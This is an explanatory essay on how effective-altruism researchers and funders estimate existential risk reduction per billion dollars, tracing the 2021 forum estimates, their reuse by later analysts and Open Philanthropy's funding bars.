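# Estimates of existential risk reduction per billion dollars in AI, biosecurity and nuclear work

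## What "basis points per billion dollars" measures

An existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war are among the sources that worry researchers most. Foundations and individual donors fund work against all three. Many of these donors are connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money can do the most good. Because donors cannot fund everything, some of them and the researchers who advise them have tried to estimate how much spending another billion dollars on prevention would lower the chance of catastrophe.

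Estimates of existential risk reduction usually use basis points. A basis point (bp), a term from finance, is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a fall in risk from 10.00% to 9.99% is one bp. Dividing the basis points of risk that a project removes by its cost in billions of dollars gives "bp per billion". Many writers instead give the cost of one basis point. Dividing 1,000 by that cost in millions of dollars converts it to bp per billion. Published estimates include costs at or near each of the four below.

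| Price of one basis point | bp per billion | What $1 billion does to a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200 | 10% falls to 8% |
| $100 million | 10 | 10% falls to 9.9% |
| $1 billion | 1 | 10% falls to 9.99% |
| $20 billion | 0.05 | 10% falls to 9.9995% |

The estimate in the top row is 4,000 times as optimistic as the one in the bottom row. Some estimates use a smaller unit, the microdoom, which the forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. One basis point equals 100 microdooms. The smaller unit suits estimates about one person's career, which would be small fractions of a basis point.

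### The formula

Nearly every estimate of this kind, however elaborate, comes down to three inputs:

bp per billion = 10,000 × risk × share of that risk removed ÷ cost in billions of dollars

The factor of 10,000 converts probability to basis points, since a probability of 1 is 10,000 basis points. Risk is entered as a fraction, so 4% is 0.04. People in this field call the share of risk removed "tractability".

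In an invented example, an engineered pandemic has a 4% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and a $2 billion early-warning programme would remove one hundredth of that risk. The programme would therefore reduce existential risk by 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 4 basis points. Dividing by the cost in billions gives 2 bp per billion dollars, or $500 million per basis point.

People also do this in their heads. *.01% Fund* (Linch, 2022) proposed a grant-maker that would look for projects able to remove at least one basis point of risk if everything went well. Six months later Linch, who had been working at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had no plans to launch it. One participant in the comments argued that the target was not crazy, because a project that removes 5% of a 3-percentage-point risk reduces it by 15 basis points.

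The share of the risk that a programme removes is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate. An accountant could more or less check the programme's cost, and there are published, though disputed, estimates of the risk. In the pandemic example, the share of one hundredth was an assumption, and one thousandth would have looked just as reasonable. Because the inputs are multiplied and divided, a tenfold error in the share changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the risk.

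### Four things a quoted figure can leave open

Two people can quote the same number of basis points and mean quite different things.

The simplest confusion is between absolute and relative reductions, which the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). A relative reduction of a risk r by a fraction f leaves (1 − f) × r, so a 20% cut takes a 10% risk down to 8%. An absolute reduction leaves r − f, so a 20% cut takes a 30% risk down to 10%. Basis points are always absolute. In the pandemic case the programme removed 1% of a 4% risk, which is 4 basis points. Treating that 1% as an absolute cut would give 100 basis points, which is 25 times too high. The size of this error is always one divided by the starting risk, so it is largest for the smallest risks. The mistake is easy to make. One reader of Linch's proposal had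 to ask whether "0.01%" meant 0.01 percentage points (it did), and another pointed out that the absolute version is much better value for money.

A figure in basis points per billion dollars can be an average or a marginal one. Suppose the first billion spent on early warning removes 3 basis points, because it goes to the obvious projects, and the second removes 1. The average is 2 bp per billion, but a donor who arrives after both billions are spent should expect less than 1. That donor needs the marginal figure, the effect of the next dollar. People easily confuse the two, as in the thread under *.01% Fund*. One commenter reasoned that at $1 billion per basis point, $100 billion would buy a full percentage point, and thought that a poor deal. Another used the same price to calculate that averting certain extinction would cost $10 trillion, and called it a bargain. Both assumed that the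 price stays constant as spending grows. A reply objected that the first $10 billion might buy very good things and the next billion much worse ones, and that most existential risk may not be reducible at all. Humanity may be doomed whatever anyone spends, or safe by default. That objection seems right, so a figure in bp per billion holds only near the level of spending for which it was estimated.

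The period of time matters more than either. Thorstad distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe within one stretch such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance that catastrophe happens at least once over many such stretches. If the risk is the same in every century, then over N centuries:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − risk per century)^N

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the cumulative risk over ten centuries is about 89%. Cutting this century's risk by ten basis points cuts the thousand-year risk by only about 1.3 basis points, because humanity has only about a 13% chance of surviving the following nine centuries. A basis point off this century's risk is therefore worth much less than a basis point off the thousand-year risk.

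Thorstad uses this against a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom multiplies that probability by 10^16 future lives spread over a billion years, so the risk must be cumulative over that whole period. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long under a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be around two in a million. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so on this model Bostrom's seemingly tiny reduction would require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

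The difference between the two kinds of basis point depends heavily on the assumption that risk is constant. If the danger is high now and will soon drop to a permanently low level (the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad largely sets aside in that paper), then most of the total risk falls in this century and the two are nearly the same. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* pointed out that two people can agree on how much a project lowers risk over a given period, yet one can credit it with averting 100 times as many microdooms of total risk because that person expects the dangerous era to be 100 times shorter. Thorstad recommends working with the risk in nearby centuries, because people alive now have some control over it and very little over later risk. Most estimates of value per dollar do the same, and from here on, "existential risk" without a date means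 risk this century.

Lastly, a basis point may be of extinction risk or of existential risk. Extinction risk is the chance that no humans survive. Existential risk is wider. Bostrom's standard definition includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the whole world. Extreme climate change might reduce the number of people the Earth can feed without making humanity die out any sooner. To analysts of existential risk, these outcomes seem about as bad as extinction.

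Nobody can be sure when the wide definition applies. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship that looks permanent. An observer shortly after the takeover could not be certain that it was. Extinction is easy to recognise and simpler to model. Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction partly for that reason, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) does the same in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. The choice of definition probably matters more for nuclear war than for AI, since a war that kills most people but not all of them may count in full on the wide definition but does not count at all on the narrow one.

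### How the other risks change the figure

The formula above is not quite right because it treats each danger as if it were the only one. A participant in the *.01% Fund* discussion gave the example of a project that eliminates a 1% risk entirely. If there are no other risks, total risk falls from 1% to 0%, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent risks add up to 99%, the project raises the chance of surviving everything from 0.99% (0.99 × 0.01) to 1%, so total risk falls from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of one basis point.

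Another reader thought the starting figure should be 100%, so the participant added dates to the example. If there were a 1% chance of a fatal pandemic in 2030 and a 99% chance of a fatal AI catastrophe in 2040, preventing the pandemic would most likely give humanity only ten more years.

The participant suggested counting proportional changes in the chance of survival instead. On that measure the project scores about 1% in both situations, so people who disagree about AI can still agree about a vaccine. Linch found the point reasonable but had chosen absolute basis points, partly for simplicity and partly because they are easier to compare with figures from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. A better reason to keep them is that, if what matters is humanity's chance of survival, preventing the pandemic achieves less in a world that AI is about to destroy. A measure that ignores this would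 mislead a donor choosing between pandemic and AI work.

In practice, the correction is to multiply the estimate by one minus the total of the other risks. If the other risks total 16%, eliminating the 1% risk gains 84 basis points instead of 100, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. The correction matters a lot for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, because it reduces every biosecurity and nuclear figure to a tenth.

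### Three meanings of a price

A statement such as "a basis point is worth $1 billion" can still answer three different questions. Sempere suspects that people have often confused them and overvalued projects as a result. He wrote his analysis for the charity evaluator SoGive some years before publishing it.

One question is how much a basis point of risk reduction is worth, which can be estimated by multiplying the expected number of lives saved by the dollar value of a life. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for each year of life. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each person has forty years left, that is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion. Counting future generations raises the value further.

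Another benchmark is the cost of saving 800,000 lives through the best global health charities. They can save a life for about $5,000, so the total would be $4 billion. This figure is relevant to a donor deciding whether to switch from malaria nets to existential risk. A project that removes a basis point of risk for less than $4 billion saves more lives per dollar in expectation than the nets do, even if future people are not counted.

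The cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point with the best project still available depends on which projects exist and how much funding there is for them, not on how many people would live. Sempere tentatively puts this cost between about $5 million and about $3 billion.

He explains the difference using headphones. He once estimated that good ones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in concentration and mental health, and he would have paid $6,000 if there had been no other way to get them. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying thousands would have been silly.

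Only the cost per basis point of the best available project helps a donor rank existential risk projects against each other. A donor with $1 billion might have two proposals, one that removes risk at $50 million per basis point and one at $2 billion. Both are far below what the world is worth, and both beat the malaria-net benchmark of $4 billion, so a donor using either test would approve both without learning which to prefer. The first proposal would buy 20 basis points with the money and the second half a point, so a donor who knows that $50 million buys a basis point can see that the second is a bad offer.

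### Why nobody can measure it directly

Sempere says existential risk reduction can't be measured the way a drug trial measures a drug's effect, because no one can create spare worlds and try a different strategy in each. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 9.99% risk from a 10.00% risk would take roughly 140 million worlds with the project and as many without it. We have only one world, and humanity reaching 2100 unharmed would be almost exactly as likely with a useless project as with an excellent one. Sempere calls dividing the credit among contributors "even more impossible". The standard method, Shapley values, averages what each contributor adds across all possible combinations of contributors, and each combination would need its own world.

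Researchers can measure some outcomes short of catastrophe. They could compare applicants who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed, or check whether lobbying leads to laws. Most kinds of project are too rare or too unusual for this to work well. Where it does work, the result is a number of careers or laws, and someone still has to judge how many basis points each one reduces the risk by, because no trial measures that.

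Estimators write down the steps by which a project might help, guess the chance of success at each, and multiply those chances together. Sempere recommends this only tentatively. He warns that other people may not accept the numbers, and that someone who takes the method far enough may stop believing the results too.

A funder who picks the proposals with the highest estimates will tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. Linch admitted that the fund might end up backing projects that "collectively save like 10 Earths", but answered that verbal judgements suffer from the same bias without anyone noticing, and that later funders could be more sceptical before large sums went out. The point about verbal judgements is fair, but neither the fund nor later funders would know how far to discount the estimates, because there are no measured outcomes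 to compare them with. When a commenter asked what existing projects had achieved in percentage points, Linch replied that there was no effectiveness model on hand for any of them.

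## The 2021 forum question: what people would pay for one basis point

In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch and later proposed the .01% Fund, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, how many dollars the movement should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01%). He asked them to assume the money came from a funder like Open Philanthropy, which shares the movement's aims and has ample money. The answers were brief and mostly guesses, but several later calculations use them as data.

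Linch wanted a price to help research organisations decide what not to study. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts this century's existential risk at about one in a million (0.01 basis points) from asteroids and about one in a thousand (10 basis points) from climate change. If one basis point is worth $100 million, eliminating the asteroid risk is worth $1 million and eliminating the climate risk is worth $1 billion. A research group that can't think of a useful asteroid project for less than $1 million should study something else, at least if existential risk is its only reason for caring about asteroids. Linch thought a price might also help people choose between earning money to donate and working on the risks directly.

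The question had no time limit until readers asked about one, and Linch then told them to consider the next 100 years. Readers also argued about the word "existential", which he eventually defined as a permanent loss of more than half the value that intelligent life from Earth could otherwise achieve. One reader suggested asking instead what a funder should pay to deflect an asteroid with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. Linch doubted that more rewording would change the answers much, and he was probably right, given how widely the answers varied.

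### Linch's own prices

Linch answered in tiers. At $100 million per basis point (10 bp per billion), he would fund a project if the estimate was "resilient". At $300 million, he leaned towards funding if the opportunity was about to disappear, and otherwise wanted more research first. At $1 billion, he leaned weakly against funding the work yet but favoured research and seed money, because the movement might get richer and governments or other billionaires might pay for the more clear-cut projects. Far above $10 billion, he opposed funding and mostly opposed research too. He made an exception for something like a guaranteed $100 trillion plan to solve AI risk, which he thought would deserve a research project but not the movement's direct funding.

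When a commenter asked where these numbers came from, Linch explained that he had started with one project that people had gone from rejecting to accepting over a few years, without any particularly important new evidence, and had worked out roughly what price that change implied. He then raised the price twice, first because he suspected he was too optimistic about the project and again because he expected more money to arrive. He declined to give a source on the project when asked, so the best-known price for a basis point rests largely on his view of a project that nobody else can look up.

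A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes fairly small grants for work on existential risk, had given him numbers similar to his own in conversation. A friend had divided all the movement's money by all the remaining risk, adjusted for diminishing returns, and got similar or slightly lower prices. With $50 billion, a figure another respondent used, and Ord's total risk of one in six (1,667 basis points), the friend's method gives $30 million per basis point before the adjustment. But this is only the price at which the movement could just afford to eliminate all existential risk, and it doesn't show whether any project can reduce risk at that price.

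Linch said he would accept the same price per basis point for tiny reductions. Removing a tenth of Ord's asteroid risk for $100,000 would be a reduction of a thousandth of a basis point, or exactly $100 million per basis point. He called that a pretty good deal if people outside the movement could run the project with little oversight. He added that he didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate of an effect that small.

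In September 2022 he added a warning, which also appears in *.01% Fund*, that the prices were off the cuff and "very not robust". He didn't think they were crazy, partly because others had independently reached similar ones, and he thought people short of time could reasonably use them as a rough guide. But he worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a number because others use it, and each new use makes it look better supported. By then he saw more reasons to think his prices were too low than too high.

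### The other answers

Oliver Habryka's "very rough gut estimate" was $1 billion per basis point, and probably more at the margin. He thought the movement was already funding projects that were definitely more cost-effective than that, but saw little hope of expanding them a lot without losing that cost-effectiveness. $1 billion seemed reasonable to him because money was plentiful and other things were scarce.

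Zach Stein-Perlman first estimated $50 million for a well-chosen mix of AI alignment research, AI governance research and movement-building, then doubled it to $100 million for money that is less well directed. He then considered whether he would take $100 million away from organisations working on the long-term future in exchange for one basis point, and decided he would not. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its history, and he thought $100 million granted reasonably well would achieve more than a basis point. He therefore halved his estimates to $25 million of well-directed money, or $50 million of less well-directed money. He suspected that other people's answers were too high because they had named a sum they felt comfortable saying could buy a basis point, as he had at first.

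Simon Skade gave the only answer that showed how the price changes with the amount spent. He assumed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed what the risk over the next 100 years would be if some of that money vanished.

| Money lost | Skade's guess at the risk | Price per bp of the money in this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
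| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

Skade reported only the $154 million figure, and the other prices are calculated from his guesses. Losing all the money would add 700 basis points of risk, an average of $71 million per basis point, so his last $2 billion reduces risk a little under half as much per dollar as the average. Someone who expects the good projects to run out early, as Habryka seemed to, would expect a much steeper decline, and nothing in the thread could settle which view is right.

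William Kiely assumed the conclusion and worked backwards, which he called "a wrong method". Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a fund for global health. Kiely took $4,250 as the cost of saving a child's life through global health. At that price, saving the 800,000 lives that one basis point represents would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point, so the estimate depends mainly on Todd's multiplier. Kiely also pointed out that if Todd had been counting future generations, which Kiely left out, the true cost of a basis point would be higher.

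Kirsten Horton, who posts as Khorton, left out the multiplier. Assuming 7 billion people alive and a cost of $5,000 to save a life, she calculated 7 billion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $3.5 billion, which she thought people should be willing to pay even if they didn't care much about future generations. Linch agreed with the reasoning but noted that the movement had far less money than that price implies.

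Nuño Sempere extended Horton's calculation to the future. He valued the future at N × X ÷ d, where N is the number of people alive at any time, X is the dollar value of a year of life, and d is the annual discount rate. With 10 billion people, $10,000 per year of life and a 3% discount rate, one basis point of that value is $333 billion. With 7 billion people, $5,000 and 5%, it is $70 billion. Sempere's own discount rate was closer to zero, and at 0.01% the first case comes to $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. One reader thought the constant population made the model unrealistic. Sempere replied that, if anything, it understated the value of the future. But he also came to see his figures as upper limits that would never matter in practice, because somebody could probably sell the same reduction for much less.

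| Respondent | Price of one bp | bp per billion | What the price stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | $25–100 million | 10–40 | Cost of the best work still available |
| Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | Cost of the best work still available |
| Linch | $100 million–$1 billion | 1–10 | Cost of the best work still available |
| Habryka | $1 billion | 1 | Cost of the best work still available |
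| Kiely | $34–340 million | 3–29 | Global health benchmark, divided by Todd's multiplier |
| Horton | $3.5 billion | 0.3 | Global health benchmark |
| Sempere | $70 billion and up | 0.014 or less | Value of the future |

Much of the disagreement in this table comes from people answering different questions, rather than from different views about existential risk. Sempere and Stein-Perlman could agree about every project and still give prices a thousand times apart, because one was estimating what the future is worth and the other how much risk reduction money can buy.

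### From spending limit to estimate

The .01% Fund adopted Linch's range of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, counting staff as well as money. At this stage the range was still a limit on what to pay. The fund would have made seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million and let larger funders take over the projects that did well. It would have put most of its money outside AI, because Linch thought the strategic picture in AI was too unclear for a target in basis points to help much.

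Other people soon used the range as an estimate of what money achieves. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022) divided it by 800,000 lives and got $125 to $1,250 per life saved, well below the $4,500 that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated for global health. Joshua TM, who co-leads biosecurity grantmaking at the foundation Effective Giving, objected in a forum comment. He wrote that proposing that GiveWell only endorse charities that save a life for $500 would not show that any such charity exists. It also seemed to him that Linch's willingness to pay already counted future lives, so it couldn't show that the work is worth funding for the sake of people alive now. He added that some projects only stop a catastrophe from killing everybody, rather than preventing it, so they save fewer than 8 billion people. He was worried about "long citation trails" in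 which influential claims turn out to rest on very rough guesses.

I think he was right about the main point, and the trail kept growing.

*Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (Vasco Grilo, 2022) compares a climate charity fund with six cost-effectiveness bars, in basis points (bp) of existential risk reduction per billion dollars: 0.05 from Open Philanthropy (based on its $200 trillion per world saved), 1 from Habryka, 1 from an anonymous person, 3.33 from Linch's middle tier, 6 from Skade and 10 from Kiely. Grilo left out Horton and Sempere because their answers seemed to understate the bars they would actually set. The median was 2.17 bp per billion, or about $460 million per basis point. He estimated that the fund achieves 0.64 bp per billion, roughly a third of the median, and concluded that fighting climate change is not among the most effective ways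 to reduce existential risk.

With only six numbers, the median depends heavily on who is on the list. It falls to 1 without Kiely's worked-backwards answer and rises to 3.33 without Open Philanthropy's. The climate fund falls short of both medians, by factors of 1.6 and 5 respectively. David Denkenberger, who studies resilience to catastrophes, commented that the list also mixed two questions: Open Philanthropy's figure was for the last dollar it expected to spend, while the forum respondents gave a bar for spending now. He thought the last dollar was the better test, and the climate fund easily passes Open Philanthropy's 0.05. Grilo replied that money moves fairly freely between these funders, so their last dollars should be about equally effective, and that Open Philanthropy's number was lower mostly because it was deliberately conservative.

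Grilo later used the median in *How much donations are needed to neutralise the annual x-risk footprint* (2022), where he took it as the actual cost-effectiveness of the Long-Term Future Fund. He spread Ord's risk evenly over the years and over everyone alive, which gave each person about 0.23 trillionths of existential risk a year. He then calculated that a donation of $1.07 to the fund would cancel that amount. This is partly circular, because one of the bars behind the median, Kiely's, began as an assumption about how good that same fund is. Grilo said the result was not resilient, though he thought it was correct to within a factor of 100.

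Two years later, Grilo's *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024) used the same number, expressed as 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. Grilo multiplied it by 1.4 × 10⁵² expected future lives to illustrate a style of argument that he went on to reject. The bars were for existential risk, and he assumed that people would have given similar ones for extinction, though he thinks human extinction is very unlikely to be an existential catastrophe. Sempere also mentions a private document in which Thomas Kwa prices a wide range of the movement's work by reasoning back from Linch's figure.

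### SoGive's standard

In *Thresholds #1: What does good look like for longtermism?* (2023), the charity evaluator SoGive first tried to use the size of the future to calculate a threshold for recommending charities that work on the long-term future. SoGive's top standard for charities that help people now is £5,000 per life saved. It estimated that extinction would mean the loss of between 8 billion beings, the number of people now alive, and 5 × 10⁵⁵. Reducing the total risk over all time by one basis point would therefore save between 800,000 and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives, worth between £4 billion and £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ at £5,000 each. The upper figure far exceeds all the money in the world, which is probably between £10¹³ and £10¹⁴.

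SoGive then tried to convert this into a price for reducing this century's risk. It first assumed a small future of 800,000 years and 10¹⁴ people, with the same risk in every century. Lowering the total risk by one basis point would require cutting the risk per century from Ord's one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a fall of 1,656 basis points. SoGive divided the value of the lives saved by 1,656 and got about £30 billion per basis point. With the largest future, the answer was £1.5 × 10⁵². But this method treats every basis point of the fall as equally valuable. On this model, humanity has practically no chance of lasting 800,000 years unless the risk per century is very low, so nearly all the long-term benefit comes from the last few basis points.

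This range doesn't help anyone choose a charity. The bottom is Horton's calculation in pounds, and the top would approve any project with the slightest effect. SoGive had said that a threshold is no use for picking the best charities if almost all good charities pass it or almost all fail it. It therefore turned to the forum answers, added Open Philanthropy's figure and the anonymous one from Grilo's list, and found a median of $1 billion per basis point. SoGive converted this to £750 million and adopted it as its tentative "Longtermist Gold Standard".

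A reader asked why SoGive had preferred the commenters' median to its own calculation. Its lead researcher replied that the calculation was only one estimate, made by a totally different method, and looked like an outlier. SoGive guessed that the commenters' prices were lower because they had implicitly discounted for uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that most of them were estimating what a basis point costs, while SoGive had calculated what one is worth. SoGive warned that the numbers were not robust enough for the most important decisions, and recommended a proper survey of funders, charities and experts. Another reader thought that work on slowing down AI could easily cost $1 million per basis point, about a thousandth of the new standard.

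### How much the agreement is worth

SoGive described the answers as clustering around $1 billion, but they range from $25 million to $100 trillion, so $1 billion is more the middle of the list than a point of agreement. Open Philanthropy's and Sempere's figures help keep that middle value high. The four forum respondents who priced the best work still available gave answers that differ by a factor of 40, with a median between about $130 million and $580 million, depending on which of Linch's tiers counts as his answer.

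The estimates are also less independent than the number of names suggests. The respondents were a handful of readers of the same forum who chose to reply and could see each other's answers. Stein-Perlman contrasted his view with Linch's, Skade cited Horton, and Sempere presented his answer as a complement to hers. People who thought the question unanswerable could simply skip it, so their view may be underrepresented. The grantmaker and the friend who gave Linch similar numbers are better evidence, but they belonged to the same circle, and the friend's method would produce a price of this size for any movement that was as rich and as afraid.

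AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, a rough estimate from outside the thread, puts the annual cost of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.01% between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. The bottom of that range is close to SoGive's median, but it is a cost per year, and the top is more than 3,000 times the bottom. Sempere suggests the Delphi method as a better way to poll people. Participants write down their own estimates and reasons before they see anyone else's, and then revise them. The forum thread skipped the private first step, so we can't tell how much people agreed before they read each other's answers.

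An exchange about institutional reform shows how a familiar number can make a misreading look plausible. According to the write-up of a model of powerful institutions, such as the US president's executive office, spending $100 million a year for ten years could reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, or 100 bp per billion dollars. A reader checked the spreadsheet and found that it described an effort lasting a century, while another passage referred to spending $100 million a year on a single institution. Ten institutions for a hundred years would cost $100 billion, or 1 bp per billion, which the reader remarked was in the range of the values Grilo had collected.

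One of the authors replied that the model assumed a single payment of $100 million per institution, with effects over the following hundred years. The higher figure was therefore the right reading, provided the estimates for each institution were roughly correct. The hundredfold difference between the two readings of the spreadsheet came entirely from whether the $100 million was paid once or every year for a century. The author wanted people to take the absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt" because the model's main purpose was to rank institutions. The reader still found 100 bp per billion quite optimistic.

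## Funders' bars, from the last-dollar estimate to 2026

Unlike the people who answered the 2021 question, a foundation has to spend the money, and it turns down projects that would do some good because the same dollars would do more elsewhere. Its funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant.

A funder with a fixed endowment can in principle find its bar without putting a dollar value on the world. It lists every project it might ever pay for, ranks them by risk removed per dollar, and works down the list until the money runs out. The last project it funds shows how much risk its last dollar removes. A new proposal has to remove more risk per dollar than that project, because the money for it would come from there.

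A funder's bar can rise without the world becoming more dangerous. In an invented example, a funder has $3 billion and a choice of four projects, which cost $1 billion each and would remove 10, 4, 1 and 0.5 basis points (bp) of risk. It pays for the first three, so its bar is 1 bp per billion. If a stock market crash wipes out $1 billion of its endowment, it can pay for only the first two, and its bar rises to 4. If the endowment survives but another foundation goes bankrupt and leaves a $1 billion project that would remove 3 bp unfunded, the funder replaces its weakest project with that one, and its bar rises to 3.

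In practice, a funder that plans to spend for decades has to list projects nobody has thought of yet, so its list is mostly guesswork. If it expects those future projects to be poor, it should spend more now and accept weaker grants.

Open Philanthropy has published a numerical bar for its global health work. It values a year of healthy life at $100,000 and aims for roughly $1,000 of value per dollar spent, which comes to about $100 per healthy year. Even in global health, its staff did not expect rough calculations to distinguish an 800-fold return from a 1,000-fold one. They excluded work on the far future from this system and gave it a separate share of the money.

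### The last-dollar estimate

Open Philanthropy once tried to estimate how much its last dollar could reduce existential risk. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation, put the cost at "roughly $200 trillion per world saved, in expectation" in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021).

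Cotra explained that the figure of $200 trillion per world saved comes from dividing a proposed spend of billions of dollars by the small fraction of a world it would save. For example, a $2 billion programme that reduces the risk by a tenth of a basis point has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and $2 billion times 100,000 is $200 trillion. A basis point is a ten-thousandth of a world, so it costs $20 billion, which is a rate of 0.05 bp per billion. Cotra thought this was quite good value. She reckoned that $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's output, as if everyone on Earth worked on this one problem for about 18 months.

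The estimate was based on a programme of research to speed up the response to new pathogens. The programme probably wasn't the best project Open Philanthropy could think of. One forum reader thought the foundation had studied it because the case for it seemed robust and it could absorb a lot of money.

Robustness and size mattered because Cotra's team wanted to know what would happen if Open Philanthropy gave all its money to "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future. Open Philanthropy also funds work that helps people soon, and the staff were fairly confident that they could spend the entire endowment there on things that seemed good. They asked because they were less sure that this was true of longtermist work, and worried about ending up with something like a Pascal's mugging, a bet in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify any expense.

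Cotra called the figure conservative and a lower bound, so the last dollars spent should reduce existential risk by at least 0.05 basis points per billion, which means a basis point should cost at most $20 billion. She also said that Open Philanthropy at the time thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective than the pandemic programme, which was a fallback the foundation could spend heavily on if it ran out of better ideas.

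### What a floor is good for

Linch first thought $20 billion per basis point was the actual bar. This confused him because the figure was far from both his own estimates of what another dollar could do and what Open Philanthropy's grants seemed to imply. If the foundation funded everything better than that, the projects it only just rejected would have to be worse, but to Linch they looked a good deal better. He wondered whether grantmakers might be 100 times less optimistic than he was about reducing risks other than AI.

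The size of the endowment also makes $20 billion per basis point implausible as a working bar. At that price, the $50 billion that people then attributed to the whole movement would remove 2.5 basis points of the 1,667 in Ord's estimate of total risk. A funder who believed risk reduction was that expensive would have little reason to work on existential risk for the sake of people alive today.

Linch had argued that if the world is worth $200 trillion, the movement should keep spending until a basis point costs $20 billion. Another reader thought this confused the value of the world with the budget. Linch's rule would be right for a funder with unlimited money, but the movement had perhaps $50 billion, and the reader expected it to spend about 3% to 5% of that a year, whatever the world was worth. The objection seems correct, and it is why the list in the invented example needed no figure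 for the value of humanity.

Linch accepted that the estimate was a lower limit on what the last dollar achieves, but he questioned its usefulness. He would have preferred a tight upper limit, because a funder can safely accept any project that beats it. A lower limit only helps a funder decide which projects to reject. Open Philanthropy can turn down anything that costs more than $20 billion per basis point, but hardly anyone proposes such projects.

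The reader who had explained the floor to him agreed that it wasn't useful in general, but thought it helped with Cotra's question because even the floor easily beat the charities that GiveWell recommends. Linch tested that claim by counting only people alive now. At 800,000 lives per basis point, $20 billion comes to $25,000 per life, about five times what the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, needs to save one.

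Linch thought the true difference might be smaller. An existential catastrophe would kill adults and people in rich countries, while bed nets mostly save small children in poor ones, so the lives aren't directly comparable. He guessed that the pandemic programme might be within a factor of ten of the nets and slightly ahead of giving cash to poor households. He would still choose the pandemic programme over the nets because he cares about future generations, but he described that as a claim about values, not facts.

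The other reader conceded the point and claimed only that people who already care a lot about the long-term future should also believe that at least $10 billion could be spent on it very effectively. The estimate is not a reason for anyone else to switch from funding malaria nets.

### How the 2022 crash moved the real bar

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. Its charitable arm had quickly become a major funder of work on AI risk and pandemics, and that money disappeared. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that his foundation had no money in FTX but would now have to consider many more projects and so fund a smaller share of them. The bar would have to rise for the same reason it rose from 1 to 3 in the invented example.

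Open Philanthropy's endowment had also shrunk. Much of it came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, had fallen sharply. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had dropped by half and then recovered half of the loss, which would leave them at about three quarters of their peak. It paused most new longtermist grants for a couple of months while it worked out a new funding bar.

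*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky 2023) explains how the foundation ranked grants. Each team leader ranked the team's grants from the previous 18 months by asking which of any two grants the foundation would make if it could make only one. Karnofsky merged these lists and added a number of grants that FTX's funders had made. Sometimes the first $1 million of a grant ranked much higher than the second, because extra money does less for a project that already has some. The rankings drew on rough estimates of impact and on the grantmakers' intuitions.

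Karnofsky then worked out how much the foundation could afford to spend each year. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting capital every year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in about 50. Spending slightly below 5% can continue forever. He cautiously assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of the foundation's money, compared with about 30% up to then.

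The last step was to divide the ranked list into tiers and add up the cost of funding each tier and everything above it. Open Philanthropy decided to fund tier 4 and better, plus tier 5 where a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the dollars it had granted to longtermist work in the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single estimate of the share that would still qualify. He didn't think the other 45% had been bad grants, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or grow, because so many good projects had lost their funding.

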